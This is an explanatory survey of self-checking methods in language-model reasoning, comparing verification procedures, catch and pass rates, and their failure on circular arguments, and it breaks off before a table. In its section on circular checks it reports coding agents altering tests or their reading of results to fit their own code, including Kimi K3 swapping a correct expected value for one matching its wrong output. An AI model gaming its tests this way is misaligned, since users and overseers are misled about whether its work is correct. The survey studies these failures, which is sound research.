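# Self-checking in language model reasoning, and whether it catches circular arguments

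## Self-checks, references and three kinds of circularity

In self-checking, a language model rereads reasoning it has written and judges whether it holds. Language models tend to answer hard questions more accurately when they first write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. A model can check this reasoning before it commits to an answer, for example by redoing a sum, comparing a claim with the question or looking for a counterexample. Developers prompt and train models to do this, and many recent models do it unprompted. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek-R1 family, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

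A model that checks its own reasoning may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the original mistake. In the worst case, the reasoning assumes the conclusion it is meant to support, and the check relies on the same assumption. To determine whether self-checks catch this circularity, we first need to specify which things a check compares.

### Steps and the things they are checked against

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about whether California or Texas has the larger population. The answer has four sentences: Texas has 39.53 million people; California has 39.24 million; thus Texas has more people than California; so the answer is Texas.

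Each sentence here is a step, a unit of the chain that makes a claim and can be right or wrong. Where one step ends is partly convention. Jacovi and colleagues work with standalone sentences, while *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cuts at every line break. A check compares a step with some stated material, called its reference, and the same step can pass against one reference and fail against another. The third step is right when compared with the two steps before it, since 39.53 is more than 39.24. Compared with a census table, the whole answer fails because the figure for Texas is wrong.

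Jacovi and colleagues built their labelling scheme on this split. Annotators compared factual steps with paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. They compared inferential steps with the question and the earlier steps, assuming that every stated fact was true. Some steps needed both comparisons. Agreement between annotators was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for inferential ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 18% of the answers, fewer than three annotators agreed on a label for at least one step. This disagreement adds some noise to any experiment that scores a model's checking against human step labels.

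A verifier is whatever judges the reasoning. It may be the model that produced the reasoning, another model, or a program such as a test suite or a proof checker. In a self-check, a model judges its own reasoning, and in self-correction it then tries to fix the problems it found. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) separates intrinsic self-correction, in which the model supplies its own feedback, from extrinsic self-correction, in which other models or tools supply it.

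Many self-checks happen in the middle of a chain of thought. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a sentence as a self-check if it is meant to confirm or refute something the model has already stated, for instance by recomputing a value or searching for a counterexample. Kang and colleagues classify a re-check as confirmatory if the answer stays the same, right or wrong, and corrective if a wrong answer is replaced by a right one. (A wrong answer can also be replaced by another wrong one, and a right answer can be lost.) Suppose the model in the population example adds, "Let me double-check, 39.53 is larger than 39.24, so Texas." This is a confirmatory re-check of a wrong answer. The arithmetic is correct, but the model doesn't examine the population figure. A re-check of a correct answer should leave it unchanged, so confirmation is not itself a fault, but useful and useless confirmations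 can look alike in the transcript.

### Three things called circular

Researchers use "circular" for at least three different faults, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

A repetition loop is reasoning that keeps returning to the same statements without advancing. This is what Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) mean by the title of their paper, *Circular Reasoning*. In their numerical loops, a model working on a calculation such as a long square root starts repeating a block of digits. They count a loop once the repeated stretch passes 500 tokens (a token is a word fragment or a few digits), because none of their problems requires more than 500 digits. In their statement loops, whole sentences recur, often after the model has written that it is stuck and will try again. They describe the looping text as "a logical premise for its own recurrence", but "premise" is figurative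 here, since the text makes its own repetition more probable and no claim is derived from itself.

In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) use "circular logic" in nearly the same way. Their benchmark tests process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution and not only its final answer. They define circular logic as reasoning that loops back to an earlier step, and they classify it under "simplicity" alongside redundancy, which they say wastes computation without affecting correctness. A good score in that category is therefore weak evidence that a model can spot a bad argument.

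A circular argument uses its conclusion, or something equivalent to it, as a premise. It can be short and read smoothly. The only thing it has to repeat is one proposition, which is treated as known near the start and presented as a result near the end.

A circular check relies on the claim it is checking, or on the assumption that produced that claim. The double-check of Texas above is circular because it reuses the figure that caused the error. The original answer was an argument from a false premise, not a circular argument. More serious cases occur in software. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave coding agents engineering computations to program and let them test their own work before submitting it. In one task, on how a metal hardens as it deforms, the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter. It used the misreading both in its program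 and in working out the expected test results. The program passed these tests but, once submitted, failed four of the five independent checks.

Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 completed runs, from six models current in 2026, that ended with wrong code. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and its expected results shared an error or an unvalidated assumption. Because the sample includes only failed runs, this figure does not show how often self-written tests mislead in general. Language models also assigned the categories, and the three initial judges gave differing labels in 145 of the 249 cases, which a fourth model then settled. The fault clearly exists, though. In the Kimi K3 case, the verifier was a program that really ran, but running it did not help because the model had supplied the expected values. In another 30 runs, the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit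 the code. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that reproduced its own wrong output.

Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, describe a general pattern they call "circularity of error", in which tests derived from existing code record what the code does rather than what it should do, so a bug ends up in the tests as expected behaviour. They prefer to derive tests from the written description of the task. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) includes a similar requirement in its definition of a verification loop. In this loop, a system acts, observes the result, compares the observation with the original instruction, plan or premises, and corrects any discrepancy. The observation must come through a different code path from the one that produced the result. This rules out some circular checks, but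 I think not all of them, because a misreading of the instruction can persist through any number of code paths.

### A proof that assumes what it proves

Circular arguments are the hardest of these faults to identify precisely, as a school theorem illustrates. In *Que révèle l'activité de validation de démonstration circulaire sur la compréhension*, Gautreau (2026) asked pupils aged 12 and 13 to judge several proofs, including a faulty proof that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles. The faulty proof goes as follows.

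1. Take a triangle ABC that is isosceles at A.
2. Draw the segment AO, with O on the base, that divides the angle at A into two equal angles, BAO and CAO.
3. We know that AB = AC, that angle BAO = angle CAO, and that angle ABO = angle ACO.
4. Two triangles are equal if they have a side of the same length between two equal angles. So triangles ABO and ACO are equal.
5. Equal triangles have equal corresponding angles. So angle ABO = angle ACO.

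The last equality in line 3 is the theorem being proved. ABO and ACO are the base angles, and no earlier step has shown that they are equal.

Checking whether each line of the proof is true finds no error, because every line is true of every isosceles triangle. The inferences are sound as well: the three equalities in line 3 imply that the triangles are equal, and the equality of the angles follows. Let A be "the triangle is isosceles" and B be "its base angles are equal". The proof is meant to show that A implies B, as printed above it, but it shows only that A and B together imply B, which holds for any A and B. Gautreau uses this point against an earlier reading of a similar classroom case by Miyazaki and colleagues, who held that each deduction was valid but that the way they were joined was not. On Gautreau's account, the way they are joined is valid too, so the text is a correct proof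 of a worthless statement and fails only as a proof that A implies B.

Judging the proof therefore requires knowing both the target statement and which premises the proof may use. The proof must take the target's condition as a hypothesis and end with its conclusion, and the isosceles proof does both. It must also assume nothing else that the theory doesn't already supply, and the isosceles proof fails this test. A checker whose reference contained only the target would accept the proof, because it starts and ends correctly. If the reference contained only the permitted premises, the checker could tell that line 3 was unsupported, but not that the unsupported claim was the one to be proved.

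The scheme of Jacovi and colleagues shows how easily a careful check can miss this. When it is applied to the isosceles proof, line 3 passes as a factual step, because any geometry article will support the equality of the base angles. The remaining lines pass as inferential steps, because they follow from line 3. This is reasonable for the questions about populations and sports that the scheme was meant for, where looking up the answer is a good way to justify it. But a source confirming the conclusion doesn't help a proof, because the truth of the conclusion was never in doubt.

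One pupil in Gautreau's study resisted this point for 40 minutes. When her classmates objected that nobody had yet shown the angles to be equal, she replied that they were equal. Another pupil saw that the premise was illegitimate, but proposed to fix the proof by writing "I think that ABO equals ACO". This makes the premise sound less certain, but the proof still depends on it. A real repair would drop the premise, which isn't needed because the triangles share the side AO, and two equal sides with an equal angle between them are enough to make the triangles equal.

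Real cases are often less obvious. If line 3 had said that the angles at B and C differ by zero degrees, the premise would be the same, but a search for repeated wording would miss it. A proof can also cite a theorem whose proof depends on the statement being proved. To exclude such theorems, the list of permitted premises has to be limited to results that come earlier in the order of deduction, even if later results are true.

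### Catch rate, pass rate and what a check is worth

Two numbers describe how good a verifier is. Its pass rate, s, is the share of correct items that it accepts, and its catch rate, c, is the share of wrong items that it rejects. Papers also call the pass rate the true positive rate, specificity or completeness, and the catch rate the true negative rate, recall on errors or soundness. Some papers report the false positive rate, which is 1 − c.

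Evaluating a verifier requires both its pass rate and its catch rate. A verifier that accepts everything has a perfect pass rate and a catch rate of zero, yet its verdicts are 70% accurate if 70% of the answers are right. A high catch rate also doesn't prove that a verifier recognizes the actual flaws, since one that rejects the isosceles proof because it misreads line 4 still scores a catch.

Now let a solver retry until its check accepts. Each attempt is right with probability p. It is right and accepted with probability p·s, and wrong but accepted with probability (1−p)(1−c). Rejected attempts go in the bin and the next attempt starts afresh with the same odds, so the accuracy of whatever finally comes out is the correct share of accepted attempts:

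accuracy = p·s / (p·s + (1−p)(1−c))

Checking helps if this exceeds p. Divide both sides by p and multiply out, and the condition becomes s > p·s + (1−p)(1−c). Subtract p·s from both sides, divide by 1−p, and what remains is s > 1−c, or

s + c > 1.

The verifier must accept right answers more often than it accepts wrong ones. This condition doesn't depend on how good the solver is, as long as the solver is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the same condition from Bayes' rule. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by s/(1−c), the ratio of the two acceptance rates, so a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. If the ratio is below 1, reversing the verdicts works better.

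A solver might be right 70% of the time, with a check that accepts 95% of its right answers. The average number of attempts needed to get an accepted answer is 1 divided by the chance that the check accepts a single attempt.

| Catch rate | Accuracy of accepted answers | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 70% | 1.05 |
| 0.20 | 73% | 1.10 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 96% | 1.44 |

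Accuracy rises from 70% to about 85% with a catch rate of 0.60, but only to about 73% with a catch rate of 0.20, which may not be worth the effort. More retries do not raise accuracy further in either case, because each new attempt could produce a wrong answer that the check misses. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this limit in code generation. They used a programming benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the verifier and a more thorough test suite to judge correctness. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

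Lu and colleagues call the difference between this ceiling and the solver's own accuracy the verifier gain. They compared predicted gains with those measured from actual retries for 144 pairings of small Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models. The predictions were closer at ten attempts than at three, as expected, because the formula assumes unlimited retries.

This assumes that attempts are independent, each with the same chance p of being right, and that the verdict depends only on whether an answer is right, so c is the same for every kind of error. Both assumptions may be wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer on 96% of problems. With the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because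 the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

This seriously undermines the formula. If the 70% solver always solves the same 70 problems in a hundred and never solves the other 30, unlimited retries leave its accuracy at exactly 70% for any catch rate below 1, because it keeps producing wrong answers to each hard problem until one passes the check. The check can still help, but only if the system is allowed to give up and report that it has no answer.

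Language-model judges also tend to make the same errors, so a second opinion often repeats the first. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges. Retrying within a single conversation adds a further dependence. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) points out that faulty code a model has already written becomes part of the context for the tests it writes next. A model may also be more likely to accept a wrong answer because the answer is its own, which is called the own-error effect. If so, a catch rate measured on other models' mistakes will overstate how well it catches its own.

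A circular check is the extreme case. Its catch rate is zero for errors it shares with the solution, however well it catches arithmetic slips. Kimi K3, for example, carried one misreading into both its program and its tests. With a catch rate of zero and a pass rate of 0.95, s + c is below 1, so the solver ends up at 69% (top row of the table), slightly worse than if it had never checked.

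## The case for self-checking: re-solving and questioning

There are two good arguments that a model can find mistakes in its own reasoning on a second pass, even though it has the same training and the same gaps in knowledge as on the first.

One reason for self-checking is that judging an answer may be easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a search, but checking the answer 83 and 97 takes one multiplication.

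The other is that a fresh question may draw out knowledge that the first attempt missed. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, show ChatGPT listing Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When they asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago. With another model, Llama 65B, only about 17% of the names in such lists were right, but the model correctly answered about 70% of the questions about individual names. These are different tasks, and the argument relies on the checking question being easier, since it supplies the name while a list requires the model to think of suitable people.

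Advocates of self-checking disagree about the first argument. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023) argue in *SelfCheck* that language models are better at generating than at checking, partly because checking is rarer in their training text. Their procedure therefore turns each check into a small problem for the model to solve.

The four best-known self-checking procedures date from 2022 and 2023. Their scores are out of date, but their designs are still in use. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) bases its verification step on two of them. The designs differ mainly in what the checker's prompt contains, and so in how easily the claim being checked can influence the verdict.

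### Critique with the whole answer in view

The simplest method is Self-Refine (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). The model writes an answer. It is then prompted with the task and that answer to give specific feedback, and prompted a third time to revise the answer using the feedback. This cycle repeats up to four times. All earlier drafts and comments stay in the prompt, so nothing is hidden from the model when it checks its work.

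This worked well when the model could find a fault by comparing the text with the instructions. On a task that required writing a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45. Its preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6. In mathematics, the gain was only 0.2 percentage points for GPT-4 and ChatGPT and zero for GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its first answers were wrong. If the 94% refers to those first answers, ChatGPT caught at most about 24% of its wrong answers, even if all its objections were to wrong answers.

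Madaan and colleagues found that the gain in mathematics exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong. ChatGPT could repair some of its errors but rarely detected them itself. When the task is to write a sentence that includes every concept on a list, the model can find a missing concept by comparing the sentence with the list. To find an arithmetic error, however, it has to redo the calculation, which it is unlikely to do when the prompt already contains a plausible solution.

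### Working backwards from the answer

Self-Verification gives the model a candidate answer but hides part of the question. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) had a model produce five candidate answers to a problem. For each candidate, the model rewrites the question and answer as a statement. The procedure adds this statement to the problem as a new condition, replaces one of the original numbers with X, and asks the model to solve for X. It repeats this ten times for each number and selects the candidate with which the model recovers the hidden numbers most often.

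For example, suppose Kylar buys 16 glasses at a full price of $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that. He pays 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = $64. To check this answer, we treat the full price as an unknown X and take the total as given. Solving 8X + 8 × 0.6X = 64 gives X = 5, which matches the problem. A wrong total of $96 would give X = 7.5, so we would reject it.

The checker isn't given the original chain of thought. It is given the answer under test, because it has to check whether that answer fits a number hidden from it. This makes the method good at catching arithmetic slips, but it is much weaker against misreadings. Suppose the model misreads the problem and discounts every glass after the first. It then computes 5 + 15 × 3 = $50. Working backwards with the same misreading, it solves X + 15 × 0.6X = 10X = 50 and recovers X = 5, so the wrong answer passes. In general, a model that applies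 the same rule in both directions without a slip recovers the original number whether or not the rule is right. Hiding the number doesn't remove the model's misunderstanding, so the check is circular in the same way as Kimi K3's tests of its own code.

Some correct answers also fail the check because they don't contain enough information to recover the missing detail. For example, knowing how much someone earned at the weekend doesn't reveal how many hours she worked on Friday. Miao and colleagues object that the method assumes such details are recoverable, which limits it to simple problems. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) points out that models also make mistakes when they rewrite the question and answer as a statement. It uses a fixed template instead, and gets better results by combining the backward evidence with how often each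 answer came up in forward solving.

Weng and colleagues used a backward check to raise the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 60.8% to 65.1%. However, taking the most common of several sampled answers reached 78.0% without any check, and adding the backward check to this vote gave 78.3%. On GSM8K problems where the candidates included both right and wrong answers, the check picked a right one 58.9% of the time, against 35.7% for a random choice, so it does provide some information, but voting evidently provides most of the same information.

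Zhang, Zhou and Xiong (2026), in *Cognitive Loop of Thought*, extend backward checking to intermediate steps. Their system first checks the final answer by recovering a hidden condition. If the recovered value doesn't match, the model splits the problem into sub-problems, solves each one and checks it backwards, then solves the whole problem again using the sub-answers. If all sub-problems at one level pass, the system skips the levels below.

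The tests used models from 2023 and 2024. With this method, GPT-4o-mini averaged 89.6% across six benchmarks, compared with 86.7% with ordinary chain of thought and 88.3% with a vote among five answers. The vote scored slightly higher on MATH, the hardest mathematics set. A comparison of the system's parts, on four of the benchmarks, is more informative.

| GPT-4o-mini with | Average accuracy | Tokens for 100 problems |
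|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 90.2% | 60,000 |
| A plain self-check of the answer | 88.6% | 98,000 |
| Sub-problems, no checks | 90.1% | 112,000 |
| Sub-problems, backward checks at every level | 91.6% | 325,000 |
| The same, skipping levels below a passed check | 93.6% | 136,000 |

The plain self-check made results worse while the backward checks improved them, which supports hiding some information from the checker. But skipping most of the checks improved results further, and fewer false alarms are a likely reason. If each check accepts 95% of correct steps and its errors are independent, a perfect ten-step solution passes all ten checks only about 60% of the time, and each false alarm can lead the model to change a correct step.

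### Hiding the draft

SelfCheck and Chain-of-Verification go further by having the model answer again without seeing what it wrote the first time.

SelfCheck does this one step at a time, using four separate model calls for each step. In one of Miao and colleagues' examples, a solution reaches the equation 6x = x² + y², and the next step completes the square to get (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4.

1. The model describes the aim of the step in one sentence: it completes the square to put the equation in the standard form of a circle.
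2. It picks out which facts from the question and which earlier steps this step relies on. Here it needs only the previous equation.
3. It carries out the aim using only that material, without seeing the original step. It finds a circle with centre (3, 0) and radius 3.
4. It compares the two results and reports whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related.

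The results contradict each other, and the original was wrong. A solution with no failed comparisons gets a weight of 1, and one contradiction lowers the weight to about 0.54. The system uses these weights in a vote among several solutions.

The step can still influence its own check, because the model reads it when describing the step's aim. To limit this, the prompt asks for a short description that doesn't copy the step. SelfCheck also assumes the earlier steps are correct when it tests a later one, so each verdict covers only whether that step follows from them.

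On 100 questions from the MathQA benchmark, GPT-3.5 scored 66.7% with SelfCheck and 55.0% when asked to check the whole solution at once. The score is the average of the pass rate and the catch rate, so the two rates sum to about 1.33 and 1.10, both above the threshold of 1. A version of SelfCheck that kept the first two stages but then asked directly whether the step was wrong scored 63.1%, or 64.2% with a worked example in the prompt. Most of the improvement therefore came from narrowing the question, and regenerating the step added only 2 to 4 points.

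Chain-of-Verification was designed for factual claims. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them, and revises the draft accordingly. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several ways of answering the questions. In the joint version, the model answers them with the draft still in its prompt. In the factored version, it answers each one in a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other questions. A further version adds a step that compares each answer with the draft.

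They tested these on biographies written by Llama 65B, using an automatic score for factual accuracy. The score rose from 55.9 without checking to 60.8 for the joint version, 63.7 for the factored version and 71.4 with the explicit comparison. Making the model reconcile its answers with the draft helped more than hiding the draft did. On lists of people by profession and birthplace, the best version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

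Even with the draft removed, the model still sees the draft's claim if the question repeats it. "Did the Mexican-American War last from 1846 to 1848?" includes the dates that the model would have to supply if asked "When did the Mexican-American War start and end?" On a harder list task, precision (the share of listed items that were right) in the factored version was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. In the joint version, where the draft was visible anyway, the two types did equally well. Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples of ChatGPT agreeing with yes/no questions whether the stated fact was right or wrong.

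| Procedure | What the checker has in its prompt | How the claim under test can leak in |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | The question and the full answer | Nothing keeps it out |
| Self-Verification | The question with a number hidden, and the answer | The answer is supplied on purpose, but the hidden number is not |
| SelfCheck | The aim of one step and the material it relies on | Through the description of the aim |
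| Chain-of-Verification (factored) | One question at a time | Through the wording of the question |

Hiding the first answer from the model doesn't help if the model has learned something false. It will give the same wrong answer to a fresh question, and the agreement will look like confirmation. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this objection to Chain-of-Verification in engineering, where answers often depend on detailed or recent information that the model lacks.

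### How much hiding the draft helps newer models

Samanta and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight open models released in 2024 and 2025, using questions from mathematics, science and common sense. In one condition, the model judged its solution with the full text in view, as in Self-Refine. In the other, it wrote up to five questions about the solution, answered each with the solution hidden, and judged the solution against those answers, as in Chain-of-Verification. Across all the models, hiding the solution raised the catch rate from 55% to 59% and left the pass rate unchanged at 89%.

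For a solver that is right 70% of the time, the retry formula with these rates gives an accuracy of about 82% with the solution in view and 84% with it hidden. This generously assumes that attempts are independent. Most of the gain comes from checking at all, and hiding the solution adds only about two percentage points.

The average conceals large differences between models.

| Model | Solution in view: catch / pass | Solution hidden: catch / pass | Sum of the two rates |
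|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 77 / 43 | 54 / 76 | 1.20 → 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 / 77 | 76 / 68 | 1.36 → 1.44 |
| Llama 3 70B | 42 / 91 | 43 / 93 | 1.33 → 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 / 95 | 35 / 90 | 1.10 → 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21 / 97 | 52 / 90 | 1.18 → 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43 / 95 | 46 / 92 | 1.38 → 1.38 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85 / 89 | 79 / 91 | 1.74 → 1.70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88 / 92 | 85 / 96 | 1.80 → 1.81 |

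The smaller Qwen models accepted almost every answer when they could see their own solutions, and hiding the solutions helped them most. Llama 3 3B rejected more than half of its correct answers when it could see its solutions, and fewer when they were hidden. The two GPT-OSS models were the best checkers and gained nothing from hiding the solutions. They caught over 80% of their errors with the whole solution visible, so models don't inevitably anchor on their drafts. The strongest models of December 2026 are much more capable than any of these, and if the pattern continues, hiding the draft may matter less for them.

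Better checking produced better answers only for some models. When the models revised their solutions using their own verdicts, with the solution hidden during the check, accuracy rose by 15.9 points for GPT-OSS 20B and 22.2 points for GPT-OSS 120B. For the other six models, the change ranged from −0.4 to +3.9 points. The GPT-OSS models wrote their solutions with hidden reasoning switched off, which probably left more errors to fix later.

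### Finding the step that went wrong

A verdict of "wrong" doesn't identify the step from which the model should start again. Samanta and colleagues address this by having the model write its reasoning in separate steps. They prompt it to write one observation, calculation or deduction per paragraph. The software stops the model at each paragraph break and calls it again with the steps so far.

If the check rejects the solution, the model receives the solution's steps as a numbered list. Without solving the problem again, it must name the first step that it cannot justify from the problem and the earlier steps. The software deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from what remains.

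In one example, Qwen2.5 32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines. In step 3 it used a faulty method, projecting onto an arbitrary perpendicular vector. After being told that its answer was wrong, it identified step 4 as the error and restarted from there, so it kept the faulty method and got another wrong answer. On the next round it identified step 3, used a different method and got the correct distance, 7. Across the experiments, restarting from before the first error succeeded 2.7 times as often as restarting after it.

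To test whether the divisions between steps mattered, the researchers joined the same solutions into continuous text and asked the models to quote the passage where the error began. The restart point came before the first error in 47.5% of cases, compared with 65.5% for numbered steps. The reference for the first error was the consensus of three Claude models, which agreed unanimously 68% of the time. Much of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of quoting accurately, since the software couldn't use 26.9% of the quotations but only 0.8% of the step numbers. When both methods gave a usable location, numbering helped models with at least 14 billion parameters only a little. They pointed too late in 25% of cases with numbered steps and 30% without.

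This method raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers, far more than most of the models gained without that help. As with Self-Refine in mathematics, the main difficulty is detecting the error.

### Deriving the answer again or looking for a contradiction

A model can check an answer by deriving it a second time or by looking for something the answer would contradict. Suppose it calculates that Kylar pays $96 for 16 discounted glasses. The glasses cost only $80 at full price, so the model can rule out $96 without working out the discount.

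Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) compared the two strategies in *SVSR*, their work on training the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Direct derivation gave more accurate verdicts overall but leaned towards confirming the answer, which they attribute to new derivations tending to follow the earlier reasoning. Checking by contradiction performed more evenly on right and wrong answers.

*S²R* (2025) had already reported the same pattern for language models: re-solving was more accurate overall but biased towards judging answers correct, while checking from a different angle was less biased. It also found that models tended to re-solve even when told not to. The two accounts are so similar that they may not be independent confirmation. Qian and colleagues mixed both strategies in their training data, and the trained model caught 69% of its errors, up from 48%. The training also changed much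 else, so this improvement doesn't show how much the mixture contributed.

Checking for contradictions also has limits. The misread total of $50 passes the obvious test because it lies between $48, the cost with every glass discounted, and $80, the cost with none discounted.

### A circular argument under a backward check

Backward checking fails to catch circular arguments, though it seems a natural defence against them because it uses the conclusion in the check. The faulty isosceles proof shows why, since it lists the equality of the base angles, which it is meant to prove, among its known facts.

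Suppose the check takes the conclusion as given and hides the condition that AB = AC. The model has equal base angles and a segment AO that bisects the angle at A. Triangles ABO and ACO share the side AO and have two pairs of equal angles, so they are congruent, and therefore AB = AC. The model has recovered the hidden condition, so the proof passes. A sound proof would pass in the same way, because the check uses only the theorem's condition and conclusion, not the steps between them. The check also establishes the wrong direction, since it derives equal sides from equal angles when the proof was supposed to derive equal angles from equal sides. If the check hides the illegitimate premise instead, the model recovers it trivially, because it is the same statement as the conclusion supplied in the prompt.

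Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their method is suitable for evaluating conclusions, not the reasoning behind them. It can still catch a circular argument that ends in a wrong number. Suppose a model assumes that Kylar pays $96, subtracts $40 for the eight full-price glasses, concludes that the others cost $56, and adds the two to get $96. Checking $96 against the original problem fails, because a full-price glass would have to cost $7.50 instead of $5. But a backward check on the subtraction step alone passes, because a $96 total minus $56 for the discounted glasses does leave $40 for the full-price ones. The layered checks of Zhang and colleagues could therefore reject the answer at the top level and then approve a step that rests on it. When the top-level check passes, their system assumes the reasoning is sound and skips the steps, but a circular argument can also have a true conclusion.

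Hiding the draft creates a different problem, because the checker can't see how the proof uses each claim. A Chain-of-Verification question, such as "Are the base angles of an isosceles triangle equal?", has to make sense without the argument. The correct answer is yes, so the proof passes even though line 3 assumes the equality it is meant to prove. SelfCheck comes closer to catching this, because it prompts the model to identify the earlier material each step relies on, and the assumed equality relies on none. But it uses the reply only to decide what to show the model next, and a model that learned the theorem in training can then regenerate the equality from memory. Self-Refine shows the checker the whole proof, but this also exposes the checker to the draft's influence.

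Samanta and colleagues rightly prompt the model to find the first step it cannot justify from the problem and the earlier steps, which in the isosceles proof is line 3. But their system uses this prompt only after a check has judged the final answer wrong, and the isosceles proof should pass that check because its conclusion is true. Methods that make the model list the premises of each step test the justification for every step, whether or not the conclusion looks right.

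## The case for checking each step against listed premises

Supporters of premise checking argue that a model should judge each step only by the statements that step depends on. A model first lists those statements, and a checker then decides whether they support the step. Because the check doesn't use the final answer, it looks well suited to catching circular arguments with true conclusions.

### Steps that cite their support

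The approach goes back to *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a format called Natural Program. The model first writes out the contents of the question as a numbered list. It then numbers each reasoning step and notes which earlier lines the step uses:

1. March had 0.81 inches of rain.
2. April had 0.35 inches less than March.
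3. How much rain fell in April?
4. (by 1 and 2) April had 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches.

The software checks line 4 by prompting the model again with only lines 1, 2 and 4 and telling it to double-check the reasoning. A chain counts as valid only if every step passes. When ChatGPT solved this problem, it cited only line 2 for the subtraction. Although the answer was right, the check rejected the step because it used the figure 0.81, which comes from line 1.

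Ling and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, on six sets of problems in arithmetic, dates and letter puzzles. For each set, they used 50 chains of reasoning that human annotators had judged valid and 50 that contained mistakes.

| How GPT-3.5-turbo checked | Pass rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain at once, two worked examples | 97% | 7% |
| Each step with all earlier lines, one worked example | 66% | 48% |
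| Each step with its cited lines, no worked example | 75% | 31% |
| Each step with its cited lines, one worked example | 85% | 54% |

When the model checked a whole chain at once, it accepted almost every chain. If 70% of chains were valid, this check would raise the share of valid chains among those accepted to only 71%, whereas the full method would raise it to 81%. Removing the uncited lines improved both the rate of accepting valid chains and the rate of rejecting invalid ones, which supports the idea that irrelevant material distracts the checker. But the worked example mattered at least as much. Without it, the two rates sum to 1.06, and a check is useful only if the sum exceeds 1.

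Better checking didn't make the final answers more accurate. The researchers sampled ten chains per problem, discarded those that failed the check and took a vote among the rest. That vote was slightly less accurate than a vote among all ten, partly because the check discards chains that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, as in the rainfall example.

The check also missed misreadings, as backward checks do. In one problem, Melanie had 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and the task was to find how many pennies she had after some gifts. ChatGPT took "pennies" to mean an amount of money and converted the quarters into 250 pennies, and the check didn't catch the mistake.

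### Finding the premises afterwards

Most chains of thought don't state which earlier steps each step relies on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, add this information after a model has written its reasoning in its own way. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it.

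They compared two ways of finding this set of premises. In aggregative mapping, the model reads the question, the chain so far and the new step, and lists all of the new step's premises at once. In dyadic mapping, it considers one earlier step at a time and decides whether the new step depends on it, so a ten-step chain requires 45 decisions.

Dyadic mapping took more computation than aggregative mapping and was less precise, but it missed fewer premises. On correct solutions to GSM8K problems, GPT-4o found 94% of the true premises with aggregative mapping, and 89% of the steps it listed were true premises. With dyadic mapping, it found 99%, but only 75% of the steps it listed were true premises, because it often included steps that mattered only indirectly. Mukherjee and colleagues consider a missing premise worse than an extra one, because a missing premise can make a sound step impossible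 to verify.

The model then checks each step on its own for mathematical errors, and again alongside its premises for logical inconsistency. Finally, a program follows the premise links and marks every sound step that depends on a faulty one as what the researchers call an accumulation error.

Llama 3.1 8B wrote the test solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets, and GPT-4o inserted errors into some of the correct ones. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors in each solution. Two of the researchers reviewed 71 samples and disagreed with four premise labels and five error labels. In the baseline, the model also judged one step at a time, but it was given the question and all earlier steps. The next table gives the accuracy on GSM8K solutions whose final answers were wrong.

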